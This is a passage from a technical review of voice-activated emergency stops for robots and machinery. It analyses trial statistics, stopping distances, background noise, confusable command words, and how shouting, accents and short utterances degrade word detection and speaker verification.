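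The recordings contained 19 commands of all kinds. The system recognised 13 correctly, missed 2 and misrecognised 4, mostly because the speaker was too quiet. It also raised 11 false alarms, about 5 an hour, all of them false stop commands. An earlier version, which ran the recogniser on all sound, not just speech, raised 425 false alarms on the same recordings, nearly 200 an hour.

The team could have reduced the false stops by requiring a longer phrase, but they accepted the single word "stop" because it is what naturally comes to mind. An incident during a trial run supports their choice. A team member shouted "stop stop stop" at a colleague who was holding the emergency stop button near the forklift, and the system detected it. A detector like Sentler's would have ignored the shout because it was meant for a person and did not include the forklift's name.

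A voice stop could also help on farm machinery, since people often work alone. Glen Rains, an agricultural engineer at the University of Georgia, had trained rescuers to free people caught in farm equipment and had repeatedly heard of victims who were not found for some time. Kesselring's *CAES Researcher Collaborating On Innovative Safety System For Tractors* describes the system Rains was developing. Microphones on the tractor would pick up the farmer's voice from up to 10 metres away, and the tractor would stop and call the emergency services. The software had to learn each farmer's voice.

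A project summary in *Agri View Voice Command* (Griner, 2016) adds that the command would cut off the fuel and that the main concern was the tractor's own noise. Rains hoped for a commercial version within about three years of Kesselring's article. Neither account includes test results, and none seem to have appeared since.

### How much a perfect score proves

A score of 20 out of 20 sounds perfect, but a mediocre detector can achieve it by luck. Suppose a voice stop misses each command with probability *p*, and that the misses are independent. The chance that it catches *n* commands in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the miss rate, the less likely such a run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out miss rates that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible:

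*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With *n* = 20, the VoiceGuard trial is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 14%, or one command in seven. For the three stop commands given to the UR3e arm, the upper limit is 63%. For the 40 commands that Telkes and colleagues tested, it is about 7%, but this calculation generously treats one person repeating two phrases as 40 independent trials.

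For larger numbers the formula comes close to 3/*n*, so the number of commands needed rises quickly as the target miss rate falls. A team would need 299 commands in a row without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%, and 2,995 to show one below 0.1%. These numbers are manageable for a manufacturer. One person could say "stop" 299 times in an afternoon, though a useful test would need many speakers.

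The formula applies only when there are no misses. With one miss in 20, as in Sentler's indoor result, a similar calculation gives an upper limit of about 22% for the miss rate. For the 7 successes out of 20 outdoors, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 15% to 59%, so even the upper end is poor.

The VoiceGuard trial is also too small to show that the separate detector recognises "stop" more reliably than the AI model would. In a test of ordinary speech, the model mishandled 5 of 60 utterances, although 20 of the 60 were deliberately ambiguous or not meant for the arm. A detector that failed equally often would still have an 18% chance of catching 20 commands in a row. The reasons to use a separate detector are its speed and its independence from the network and the model, and both apply even if it recognises "stop" no more reliably than the model.

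The same reasoning applies to false stops, with hours of listening in place of commands. If false stops occur at random at a rate of *F* an hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*FT*), which falls to 5% when *F* is about 3/*T*. To show that a voice stop makes fewer than 0.1 false stops an hour, the common target for smart speakers, a team would have to run it for 30 hours without one. Sentler's tests for false detections lasted 40 minutes for each version, so even a test with no false detections could not have ruled out a rate of 4.5 an hour.

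These limits apply only to the conditions of the trial. Twenty successes in a quiet lab don't set a limit on the miss rate in a kitchen with the extractor fan running, as Sentler's two settings show.

### How far the robot travels

A robot moving at 1 metre a second, a slow walking pace, covers 10 centimetres every tenth of a second. The table shows how far it would travel after someone starts to say "stop", assuming the word takes 0.4 seconds to say and the robot keeps its full speed throughout the delay.

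| System | Route | Delay | End of the measured delay | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Cossovich | Separate detector | 0.21 s (median) | Last joint movement | 0.6 m |
| Oh and colleagues | Online recogniser | 1.2 s (average) | After deceleration | 1.6 m |
| Davila and colleagues | Recogniser on a workstation | 1.29 s (average) | Start of the robot's response | 1.7 m, plus braking |
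| *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* | Online recogniser | 1.41 s (average) | Not stated | 1.8 m |

The distances are illustrative, because these robots are stationary arms and a mobile robot would have its own braking distance. It is also unclear when the measurement began for the two systems with online recognisers. If it began with the first sound of the word, their distances are 40 centimetres shorter.

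The separate detector stopped its arm about a metre sooner than the others would have. No one has tested both methods on the same robot, and a light arm like VoiceGuard's stops quickly, so the robots themselves may explain some of the gap. They probably don't explain all of it, because the surgical arm took about six times as long just to begin responding. A general recogniser has to collect and transcribe a stretch of speech before another program can act on it.

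At the 250 millimetres a second allowed for setting-up work, the distances are a quarter as long. The UR3e would still move 35 centimetres in its 1.41 seconds, not counting the time taken to say the word, and an arm can trap somebody's hand in that distance.

Having to say a name first makes the delay longer. With Sentler's detector, the person says the name, waits a second and then says "stop", which takes nearly two seconds. A robot moving at 1 metre a second would travel almost 2 metres before the person had finished speaking.

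All four delays are medians or averages, so some stops took longer. A designer deciding how close people may stand needs the slowest stop time, which none of the four trials gives. The table also leaves out the time a person needs to notice the danger and start speaking.

A short delay also leaves time for a second attempt. When the forklift missed or misunderstood a command, the speaker usually repeated it more loudly, and the system then recognised it. Someone who shouts at a VoiceGuard-like robot can tell within about a quarter of a second whether the word has worked. With a delay of 1.4 seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre a second would travel nearly 2 metres before the person knew that the first shout had failed, and as far again before it responded to the second.

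## Background noise

A second shout helps only if the robot's microphone can pick it up over the noise that drowned out the first. Sentler's detector did well in a quiet room but badly outdoors, where the background noise was only distant traffic and children playing. Kitchens and factories can be much louder. But detection depends on how loud the voice is relative to the noise at the microphone, not on the noise level alone.

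### Signal-to-noise ratio

Engineers express this comparison as the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how much stronger the speech is than the background sound at the microphone, in decibels. If *P*_s is the power of the speech and *P*_n the power of the noise,

SNR = 10 log₁₀(*P*_s / *P*_n).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth. If both levels are in decibels, the ratio is the speech level minus the noise level.

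*Environmental effects on reliability and accuracy of MFCC based voice recognition* (Birch, Griffiths and Morgan, 2021) provides realistic speech and noise levels. The speakers sat about 30 centimetres from a microphone and spoke firmly without shouting, at an average of 68.5 dB. In open space, sound drops by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so the same voice would reach a microphone 3 metres away at 48.5 dB. The table compares the voice with two of the workshop noise levels the researchers used, assuming the noise at the microphone stays the same.

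| Distance from speaker | Speech level | SNR, workshop at 61.2 dB | SNR, workshop at 85.5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 68.5 dB | 7 dB | −17 dB |
| 1 m | 58 dB | −3 dB | −27 dB |
| 3 m | 48.5 dB | −13 dB | −37 dB |

A shout would raise all of these ratios, but it also sounds different from the calm speech in most training recordings. Indoors, a voice fades less with distance than the table suggests because walls reflect sound, but the reflections also blur the voice.

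The signal-to-noise ratio can be especially poor at a microphone on the robot. Lin and colleagues cite recordings from drone-mounted microphones in which human sounds were 2.5 to 57 dB quieter than the rotors.

### How different sounds interfere

Steady noise, such as a fan's hum, hides the parts of a word at the same pitches. It is the easiest kind to deal with because software can measure it before anyone speaks and allow for it. *Oído* (2026) reports tests of the Oído speech recogniser, which is small enough for a five-dollar chip. The tests measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. With speech 5 dB stronger than the noise, car noise added less than 0.3 percentage points to this rate, and kitchen or living-room noise added about 1 to 2 points. Noise from a cafeteria, where other people were talking, added 4.7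 to 6 points.

Background speech does more damage than other noise because it has the same pitches and rhythm as the command. It can also contain the command word, so it can trigger false stops as well as mask real commands. Audio language models may be especially sensitive to it. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), background chatter as loud as the speaker lowered the accuracy of such models by 3.9 to 12.7 points on two language tasks. A recogniser that passed its transcript to a text model lost at most 4.2 points. Google's Gemini was the most accurate model on clean speech, but its accuracy fell fastest in noise, so a designer who tested only in quiet conditions could choose the worse system.

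Impacts, such as hammer blows, are brief but cover a wide range of pitches. The word "stop" is also short, so one bang can cover most of it. Walking robots produce impacts of their own. *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition* (Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sound of a legged robot's footsteps, rattling joints and motors varies with the robot, its gait and the floor. A filter tuned on the manufacturer's concrete floor may therefore work less well on a customer's wooden one.

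Echo makes each speech sound overlap the next. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) added simulated room echo, with no other noise, to clean recordings. The word error rates of five versions of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser rose by 2.3 to 15.5 percentage points, with smaller increases for larger versions.

A talking robot also picks up its own voice. In *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026), a remote operator spoke through a loudspeaker close to the microphones on a robot's head, and echo cancellation removed the operator's voice effectively. This works because the software has a copy of what the loudspeaker is playing, but it has no such copy of the motor noise.

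Noise can even make a recogniser produce words when nobody has spoken. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four existing models produced text for 25% to 36% of recordings that contained only noise. A model trained to take account of its own uncertainty did so for 4.5%. False stops would be far rarer than this, because the invented text would have to contain the stop command.

### Two older industrial studies

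Li, Yerebakan and colleagues (2022) ran the most detailed older test of command words in industrial noise, reported in *The Effect of Different Occupational Background Noises on Voice Recognition Accuracy*. They mixed one-second recordings of 35 spoken words, including "stop", with white noise (an even hiss) or one of six work noises. Each noise had a base level of 50 to 60 dB and four other levels, from 20 dB quieter to 20 dB louder.

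The smaller of the two models compared had 1.6 million parameters and was trained separately for each type and level of noise. The larger one had 35 million parameters and a denoising stage, and was trained on all the types and levels together. Without added noise, the smaller model recognised 89% of the words and the larger one 91%. The table gives the larger model's accuracy with noise.

| Noise | 20 dB quieter | 10 dB quieter | Base level | 10 dB louder | 20 dB louder |
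|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 88% | 81% | 73% | 56% | 41% |
| Chainsaw | 81% | 77% | 57% | 42% | 26% |
| Low-frequency pile driving | 84% | 76% | 53% | 44% | 29% |
| Concrete mixer | 80% | 76% | 51% | 39% | 28% |
| Hammer | 82% | 71% | 51% | 39% | 27% |
| High-frequency pile driving | 82% | 78% | 49% | 41% | 25% |
| Weeder | 76% | 64% | 43% | 29% | 17% |

White noise did the least harm at every level, so a manufacturer that tests only with white noise will overestimate its system's reliability. The smaller model did worse throughout. With chainsaw noise, it scored 36% at the base level and 16% when the noise was 20 dB louder. The models also differed in size and training, so the comparison does not show that denoising caused the gap.

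These figures are hard to apply to a real workplace. Li and colleagues give the level of the noise but not of the speech, so readers can't calculate the signal-to-noise ratio. They say a chainsaw typically produces 108 dB, about 30 dB above their loudest chainsaw test. On the other hand, their models had to tell apart 35 words, while a voice stop needs to recognize only one.

Birch and colleagues tested voice control for an industrial drilling robot. Six people each recorded ten samples of "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the system compared every new command with that person's own samples. The researchers then mixed in noise from the robot's movement, the drill, another speaker and a workshop. They ran every combination of five levels of each noise, for a total of 15,000 tests.

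The system identified the right word 93.5% of the time in workshop noise of up to 61.2 dB. The paper reports an accuracy of 29.17% for all workshop noise above 61.2 dB in one place, but for 85 dB alone in another. Only the second interpretation is consistent with the overall accuracy of 71.31%, and it implies an accuracy of about 47% at 70.8 dB, the level in between. At 85 dB the system was therefore barely better than guessing among the four words, which would be right 25% of the time, even though the speaker was 30 centimetres from a directional microphone.

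Loudness alone did not explain the effect of background noise. Noise from the robot's own movement, at up to 65.7 dB, had little effect, while workshop noise at 61.2 dB already lowered the system's confidence. Birch and colleagues point out that the workshop recording had more energy between 300 and 3,000 hertz, the range their software uses to detect speech. A factory cannot determine from sound level alone whether a voice stop will work there.

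### Choosing words that noise does not confuse

Li and colleagues also recorded which of eight commands their models confused with one another in concrete-mixer noise at the base level. The larger model mistook "no" for "go" 29 times. The pairs "up" and "stop" and "left" and "yes" each produced around 20 mistakes or more. The researchers attribute the confusion to similar vowels. "Up" and "stop" also end in the same consonant, so if noise hides the beginning of "stop", the rest sounds close to "up".

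For a voice stop, mistaking a stop word for a movement command is worse than missing it. If a robot arm mistakes "stop" for "up", it makes a new movement, possibly into the person who shouted. If it mistakes "no" for "go", a cry of alarm could start it moving.

One way to deal with noise is to choose a more distinctive stop command. Analog Devices' *hidden power of the right words*, a chip maker's account of its own study, reports that phrases with more varied sounds are easier to detect in noise. For instance, "deliver medication" did better than "give drug". But a distinctive phrase won't help if people shout "stop" instead, as most probably will.

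Keeping "stop" and changing the other commands makes more sense. Nobody shouts "up" in a panic, so the designer can replace it with "raise" and drop "go" altogether. When a sound scores almost equally well as "stop" and as a movement command, the robot should halt, since an unnecessary halt usually does much less harm than an unwanted movement.

"Start" looks like another word to avoid, because it begins with the same sounds as "stop", but it was not among the 35 words that Li and colleagues tested. A recent review, Yiyang Li's *Speech Interaction in Industrial Noise Scenarios* (2026), wrongly credits them with finding that low-frequency pile driving makes recognisers confuse the two. They tested for confusions only in concrete-mixer noise. The review also cites their paper for noise frequency ranges that the paper does not give. Avoiding "start" may still be sound advice, but it needs other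 evidence.

### How current systems compare

Small command detectors have improved, provided they are trained on noise similar to what they will encounter. Lin and colleagues tested models on ten commands from the same public collection of spoken words that Li and colleagues used. When speech and rotor noise were equally strong, a model trained on clean speech recognised 61% of test words. Training on general background noise raised this to 83%, and training on the rotors of a different drone raised it to 90%. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −15 dB, the model trained on rotor noise recognised only 43%.

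Using several microphones can reduce missed wake words more than using a better model. Saladukha and colleagues played wake words and household noises, such as a vacuum cleaner and a television, to a smart speaker in a soundproofed room. The noise reached the device at 60 dB. The table gives the share of wake words that the same keyword spotter missed with each kind of input.

| SNR | One microphone | Best of six directional beams | Three microphones with noise cancelling |
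|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 26.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| −15 dB | 71.2% | 13.5% | 2.8% |
| −20 dB | 95.3% | 59.8% | 16.8% |
| −25 dB | 100% | 92.9% | 67.1% |

The calm voice from 3 metres away, at 48.5 dB, would have a signal-to-noise ratio of about −12 dB in this room. A single microphone would miss well over a quarter of such commands, while the noise-cancelling set would miss very few. In the loud workshop, the ratio for the same voice is −37 dB, and none of the three would be any use.

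General speech recognisers still become much less accurate in noise too. *FFASR* (2026) tested current systems in simulated rooms. Their average word error rate was 4.4% for speech close to the microphone. For distant speech it was 10.1% in light noise, 20.5% in moderate noise and 41.3% in heavy noise. The systems had almost the same error rates close up, but these differed by about 30 percentage points in heavy noise, where heavily compressed models did worst. The smallest versions of Whisper had error rates above 100% because they invented whole sentences. This is a concern for robots, which often have room only for a small model. However, *Oído* made 31% to 45% fewer errors than two other small recognisers across its noise and echo tests.

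Speech recognition accuracy tends to drop sharply between signal-to-noise ratios of 10 and 0 dB. *SQuTR* (2026), a test of spoken search queries, found stable results down to 10 dB and a steep decline at 0 dB. In *The Talking Robot* (2026), Whisper got 7.6% of characters in synthetic speech wrong at 5 dB and 35.8% at 0 dB. Both tests used longer utterances than a single shouted word, so their figures are not miss rates for "stop".

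People also struggle in such conditions. The University of Zurich describes an experiment that compared Whisper with native English listeners in static and in pub noise. The latest version of Whisper did better than the listeners, with one exception. But a human bystander can also see that somebody is in trouble.

Oh and colleagues measured their 94% accuracy on a real robot arm, using the Korean word for "start" in factory noise, with the speech 10 to 15 dB stronger than the noise. In their distance test, accuracy was above 95% up to 1.5 metres but only 87% at 2 metres, a distance a person could easily reach by backing away from the robot.

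The older studies therefore understate how well systems can perform in moderate noise, but they correctly show that performance collapses once the noise is strong enough. Better systems withstand more noise before this happens. The method that Birch and colleagues used, which matches a new sound against stored samples, still performs poorly in strong noise. *Quantization-Based Score Calibration for Few-Shot Keyword Spotting with Dynamic Time Warping* (2025) scored a recent version on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines misses and false accepts. The best variant scored 9.7 at −9 dB, and none reached 1 at −12 dB. This is partly because one threshold has to serve every noise level, since the designer does not know in advance how loud the room will be.

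### What the remedies cost in an emergency

The surest way to improve the signal-to-noise ratio is to move the microphone closer to the mouth. A headset microphone 3 centimetres away receives a voice 40 dB more strongly than a microphone 3 metres away, according to the distance rule, and no filter discussed here can gain as much. Fraunhofer IDMT's 2023 press release *Intuitive machine control using speech recognition* says that the institute's system works reliably on noisy factory floors with a headset or a fixed directional microphone, but gives no error rates.

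A headset helps only the person wearing it, so it is no use to a visitor who sees an accident coming or a worker who took theirs off for lunch. It also removes much of the benefit of a voice stop, because anyone who has to carry equipment could carry a wireless stop button instead and avoid speech recognition errors. Headsets make the most sense for people who cannot press a button or whose hands are full.

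Throat microphones pick up vibrations through the skin, which shuts out most outside noise. Hollmann and Hägele proposed them for industrial robots after analysing the noise in a joinery (*The use of voice control for industrial robots in noisy manufacturing environments*, 2008). However, the signal covers a narrower range of pitches, and Hauret, Joubaud and Bavu use a neural network to compensate (*Real-time speech enhancement in noise for throat microphone using neural audio codec*, 2025). The hiss of an "s" is high-pitched, so "stop" could lose its beginning and sound more like "up".

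Microphone arrays suit emergencies better because they serve everyone in the room. They separate speech from noise by direction, so they should help least when somebody is pinned against the noisy machine. The noise canceller in Saladukha and colleagues' tests also treats whatever it recorded more than a second before the wake word as noise to suppress, so it could filter out a person who screams for two seconds and then shouts "stop". On recordings from customers' own speakers, the detector missed 8.8% of wake words when it used only the noise-cancelled signal, more than when it used the ordinary microphone. Combining both signals worked best, so a voice stop should keep an unfiltered channel.

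*Lend me an Ear* (2026) mounts a microphone array on an industrial robot arm, which moves the array to pick up speech better. This may suit ordinary instructions, but an emergency stop should not require the arm to move first.

Noise suppression software is cheap and needs no extra hardware, but it can make recognition worse. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) ran 500 mock medical consultations through four modern recognisers, with and without a widely used denoiser, using the original recordings and versions with nine kinds of added noise. Denoising increased errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition. With hospital noise at 10 dB, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. This is probably because the recognisers were trained on noisy recordings and can use details that the denoiser removes. The study covers only one denoiser,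 and small keyword spotters may be affected differently. Still, a manufacturer should test its voice stop with the denoiser switched off before assuming that denoising helps.

Training on local noise requires nothing from bystanders, and the drone results show how much it can help. However, Baranger and Maison (2025) found in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* that training with noise made command recognisers more robust only in some configurations. The noise also changes whenever a factory buys a new machine, so the training may need to be repeated. Shoda and colleagues adapt their filter using unlabelled recordings from a robot's ordinary walks, which would make repeating the process easier. But ordinary walks are unlikely to include the crash or the screaming that might accompany an emergency.

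Even noise from the robot's own motors can change too fast for the software to track. Some of Lin and colleagues' detectors estimate the rotor noise from the previous two seconds of audio. Just after the drone changed its throttle setting, those detectors lost 9 to 16 points of accuracy until the estimate caught up. The researchers suggest resetting the estimate whenever the noise level jumps. Without a reset, a robot that suddenly speeds up is hardest to stop by voice for the next two seconds, when someone is most likely to shout at it.

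## Accent, stress and shouting

Speech software can fail on a shout even in a silent room, because engineers train most speech models on calm speech, and a frightened person shouting "stop" sounds quite different. The difference affects both whether the software detects the word "stop" and whether it matches the voice to an enrolled user, two decisions that people often confuse.

Word detection should work for any speaker, and speaker verification should work whatever the enrolled person says and however they say it. These are separate checks, so a robot that requires both can detect the word correctly and still not stop because the speaker check failed. Letting any voice stop the robot avoids this risk.

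### How a voice changes

People automatically change how they speak in noise, which is known as the Lombard effect. They get louder, their pitch rises, their vowels get longer, and more of the energy in their speech moves to higher frequencies. *Voice Conversion for Lombard Speaking Style* (2025) notes that the resulting speech is easier to understand than ordinary speech.

Shouting changes the voice further. *Shouted Speech Compensation for Speaker Verification Robust to Vocal Effort Conditions* (Prieto, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) lists three changes besides loudness. Pitch rises, as does the first formant, the lowest resonance of the throat and mouth, which helps distinguish vowels. The spectral tilt also flattens, meaning that energy falls off less steeply towards high frequencies. Recognisers work from the energy at each frequency, so all three changes alter their input.

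Fear also changes the voice, but it seems to do so less than shouting does. In *BERSting at the Screams*, Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) recorded 98 professional actors expressing seven emotions, including fear. Emotion affected the measured features of the voice less than shouting or distance from the microphone did.

### Detecting the word in a shout

The actors made their recordings at home, with a phone in 19 positions ranging from beside the face to behind a wall. They spoke, shouted and screamed nonsense phrases such as "birds make new jingles". The researchers then ran five speech recognisers, without adapting them, on the recordings. The table gives the share of words each recogniser got wrong.

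| Recogniser | Not shouted | Shouted |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper turbo | 23% | 37% |
| Whisper medium | 24% | 40% |
| FastConformer | 31% | 52% |
| QuartzNet | 51% | 83% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 62% | 95% |

Whisper turbo also got 34% of words wrong in fearful speech, compared with 22% in neutral speech. The actors used the same phrases for every emotion, so the wording can't explain the gap.

QuartzNet is by far the smallest of the five models, but training data may matter more than size. The wav2vec model is five times as large but did worse, and it was trained on 960 hours of speech, compared with 3,500 for QuartzNet.

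These error rates are for nonsense phrases, not for the word "stop". Nonsense phrases are hard because no word helps to predict the next, and Whisper turbo got 18% of words wrong even in neutral, unshouted speech close to the phone. A voice stop has to detect only one word, but a lone "stop" also lacks helpful context, and shouting adds many errors in every row.

### Accents, children, older people and impaired speech

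Word recognition accuracy also varies among calm speakers. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Toussaint Hutiri and Ding, 2022) cites earlier studies in which commercial systems made more word errors for speakers of colour, and pronunciation and dialect strongly influenced the results. Tuttösí and colleagues cite evidence that modern recognisers still do worse with some regional and foreign accents.

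Spanish words don't begin with "st", so some Spanish speakers pronounce "stop" as something like "estop". A keyword spotter trained on native English speakers may give this pronunciation a lower score. A frightened person may also fall back on their first language, and a detector that recognizes only "stop" will miss the command.

Children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, so their voices have a higher pitch and higher resonances. Shouting raises both, so a shouting child sounds especially unlike the calm adults in most training data. Some older people have weak or breathy voices, which background noise drowns out more easily.

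Dysarthria is a speech impairment caused by weak or poorly coordinated muscles, for instance after a stroke or with cerebral palsy. It blurs consonants, so "stop" may sound more like "top" or "op". The same conditions can make it impossible to press a button, so some of the people who would benefit most from a voice stop have speech that is among the hardest to recognise. None of the robot trials described earlier reports separate results for people with dysarthria, and VoiceGuard, the arm designed for wheelchair users, had so far stopped only for lab members.

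A personal detector could help users with dysarthria. The phrase detector that Kim, Choi and Kim described compares new sounds with an average of 40 recordings, and a user could record their own phrase or choose a sound that is easier to make. The robot would also need an ordinary detector so that visitors could stop it. Because either detector could trigger a halt, the robot would make more false stops than with one detector alone.

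### How speaker verification works

To enrol in a speaker verification system, the user first talks for several seconds. A neural network turns the recording into a voice profile, a list of perhaps 200 numbers. Engineers have trained the network on thousands of speakers so that recordings of the same person produce more similar lists than recordings of different people.

When somebody later gives a command, the network makes a second list from it. The software treats the two lists, *a* and *b*, as arrows and measures how closely their directions agree:

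*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The score *s* is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software accepts the speaker if the score reaches the threshold. Even when the speaker is genuine, the score is often far below 1. Gautam (2026), in *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*, found that the best model on live telephone calls had equal rates of false acceptance and false rejection at a threshold of about 0.33.

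Researchers test a verifier on many pairs of recordings, some from one person and some from two different people. At some threshold, the false-accept and false-reject rates are equal, and this shared rate is called the equal error rate. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%, while a verifier with a rate of 5% can be set to reject 5% of genuine speakers and accept 5% of impostors.

Speaker verifiers do extremely well on familiar tests but less well on more varied ones. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one recent system has an equal error rate of 0.14% on a standard set of celebrity recordings. The researchers also ran 18 public systems through 11 groups of more varied tests, covering conditions such as distance, noise, accents and short speech. The best system had an average equal error rate of about 10%.

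The equal error rate can also make a verifier look more accurate than it is. Researchers usually calculate it separately for each condition, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for shouted speech. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) point out in *InterBias-SV* that the rate does not measure the risk at the single threshold a real product uses.

### Calm enrolment, then a scream

Users will normally enrol in a calm voice but may later need to scream. Prieto and colleagues compared voice profiles using recordings of 11 men and 11 women, who each spoke and shouted the same 24 Finnish sentences. On a two-dimensional plot, the profiles formed four clusters: men speaking normally, women speaking normally, men shouting and women shouting. A shouting woman's profile lay among those of other shouting women, some distance from her own normal profile. Shouting lowers the similarity score because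 it moves the speaker's profile further from the enrolled one.

In *Improved Vocal Effort Transfer Vector Estimation for Vocal Effort-Robust Speaker Verification*, López-Espejo, Prieto and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with a stronger verifier. The table gives the equal error rates from both studies.

| Recordings compared | 2020 verifier | 2023 verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with normal | 12.9% | 7.3% |
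| Shouted with shouted | 16.4% | 9.9% |
| Normal with shouted | 27.7% | 21.8% |

Most of the harm comes from the mismatch. Shouted recordings match each other nearly as well as normal ones do.

With a fixed threshold, shouting could affect genuine users much more than the last row suggests. Suppose that genuine and impostor scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that shouting doesn't change the impostors' average. The equal error rate of 7.3% for calm commands then puts the threshold 1.46 standard deviations above the impostors' average. The rate of 21.8% for shouted commands puts the genuine speakers' average 1.56 standard deviations above the impostors' average, just above the threshold. The verifier would therefore reject about 46% of genuine users' shouts, compared with about 7% of their calm commands.

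Fear seems to have a similar effect. Kamel and colleagues compiled results for 12 speech models on recordings of actors. The average equal error rate was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral, 19.1% when both were fearful, and 25.6% when the speaker enrolled in a neutral voice and was tested in a fearful one. No other emotion produced a larger error after neutral enrolment.

Kamel and colleagues report less alarming results for shouting. In a different set of recordings, the average error rate rose only from 14.8% for normal speech to 16.2% when speakers enrolled in a normal voice and were tested while shouting. The small rise may reflect milder shouting or longer recordings. It may also reflect the choice of models, since five of the 12 were not trained to tell speakers apart, and their high error rates could mask an effect on the rest. Kamel and colleagues warn that they could not verify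 how all the test pairs were chosen, so the Finnish studies are better evidence about shouting.

Stress and noise can also compound each other's effect on error rates. With fearful speech and loud crosstalk, the seven models trained on speakers had an average error rate 9 percentage points higher than the sum of the separate effects would predict. The same warning applies, but manufacturers should still test the two together.

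An injured person may only be able to whisper. López-Espejo and colleagues found that the equal error rate of speaker verification rose from 0.6% to 9.8% when 36 English speakers' whispers were compared with their normal speech. Newer models perform better. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) reports an average score of 98.2% on this comparison, meaning that two recordings of the same speaker score higher than two recordings of different speakers about 98 times in 100.

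### One word is very little speech

"Stop" lasts roughly 0.4 seconds, and part of that is near-silence while the tongue or lips block the air for the "t" and the "p". A voice profile needs a variety of sounds. *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments* (2026) gives this as the reason software identified the right pupil for only 41% to 55% of remarks shorter than three seconds.

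Shangguan and colleagues measured how the length of speech affects error rates. Across their 18 systems, the average equal error rate on celebrity recordings rose from 4.7% with three seconds of speech to 31.2% with half a second. On a harder Chinese set, it rose from 15.6% to 36.1%.

Gautam's test is closer to a real product. It used 400 customer calls, enrolled each speaker from the first 15 seconds, and added another real speaker's voice in the silences. For utterances under a second, the best of five models had an equal error rate of 28.7%. On separate live traffic, the best result was 30.6%, and one model went from 29.8% in the first test to chance. Removing noise beforehand mostly made the results worse. One common denoiser raised the error of all four useful models by 2 to 5 points.

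Gautam recommends a strict threshold because a caller whom the system wrongly rejects can repeat the sentence. For a stop command, a wrong rejection is worse than a wrong acceptance, because the robot keeps moving while the person repeats the command.

Better training recovers some of the accuracy lost on short speech. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), the standard verifier's equal error rate was 2.4% with three seconds of speech and 18.4% with one second. A new method cut the one-second rate to 8.3%. *DAME* (2026) kept five seconds of speech for enrolment and shortened only the test speech to one second. Training for varied durations reduced its error from 4.3% to 3.3%. One second is more than twice the time it takes to say "stop", and neither result involved screaming.

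Another approach adds synthetic speech instead of changing the training. In *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification* (2025), software generated more speech from a short test recording and combined it with the real speech. This improved speaker verification results by about 15% for speech under two seconds, but the synthesis became less stable when the source recording was short.

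Enrolling speakers with the word "stop" itself should help, because the verifier then compares the same sounds. Repeating the word should help less than it seems to, because "stop stop stop" contains three times as much speech but no new sounds. Waiting for the third word also delays the halt.

### Differences between groups of speakers

Toussaint Hutiri and Ding ran the best-known older study of bias in speaker verification. They tested two models on recordings of 1,251 celebrities, using one threshold for everybody. Error rates for American men were in line with the average. For Indian women, the false accept rate was 13 times the average and the false reject rate was 1.3 times the average. The models performed worse than average overall for every group of women except Americans. Men made up 61% of the speakers in the training data, and Americans were the largest nationality, so the models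 probably learned finer distinctions among the kinds of voices most common in that data.

The 13-fold figure matters most for a command that restarts the robot, because it means the system often mistakes one Indian woman's voice for another's. For a stop command, the false reject rate matters more, because somebody can be injured if the system rejects a real command and the robot keeps moving.

More recent results look fairer by sex. In the 2026 compilation by Kamel and colleagues, the average equal error rate in clean recordings was 11.0% for women and 11.7% for men, and neither sex did consistently worse across the models. However, each sex's rate was calculated at its own threshold, so these results don't rule out the bias that Toussaint Hutiri and Ding found at a shared threshold. Age made a modest difference, with rates of 11.1% for young speakers, 13.4% for middle-aged speakers and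 13.0% for older speakers.

Accents remain a serious problem. They were the second-hardest of the 11 groups in *OpenSVBench*, with an average equal error rate of 24.8%, and even the best systems had rates of about 20% to 22%. Accent may not be the only cause, because the recordings also differ in other ways. One system had an error rate of 12.0% on dialects from the collection it was trained on and 28.9% on English accents from around the world, which suggests that unfamiliar recordings cause some of the errors.

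An accent need not cause a mismatch, since people enrol with the accent they have. A mismatch is more likely when the way they speak changes. *FROST-EMA* (2025) tested such changes with Finnish and Russian speakers. When they imitated a foreign accent in their own language, the equal error rate rose from 5.2% to 6.5% for women and from 3.3% to 3.6% for men. When they spoke their second language, it fell to 3.3% for women and rose to 4.3% for men, so the effects were small and inconsistent. *Towards Language-Agnostic Speaker Verification* (Buitrago and Hernando, 2026) reports that switching languages between enrolment and test can still reduce accuracy, which could affect someone who enrols in English but screams in Polish.

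Kamel and colleagues report almost the same error for speakers with severe dysarthria (32.7%) as for unimpaired speakers (31.8%). This is weak reassurance, because the models do so badly with everyone that the test is unlikely to reveal a difference.

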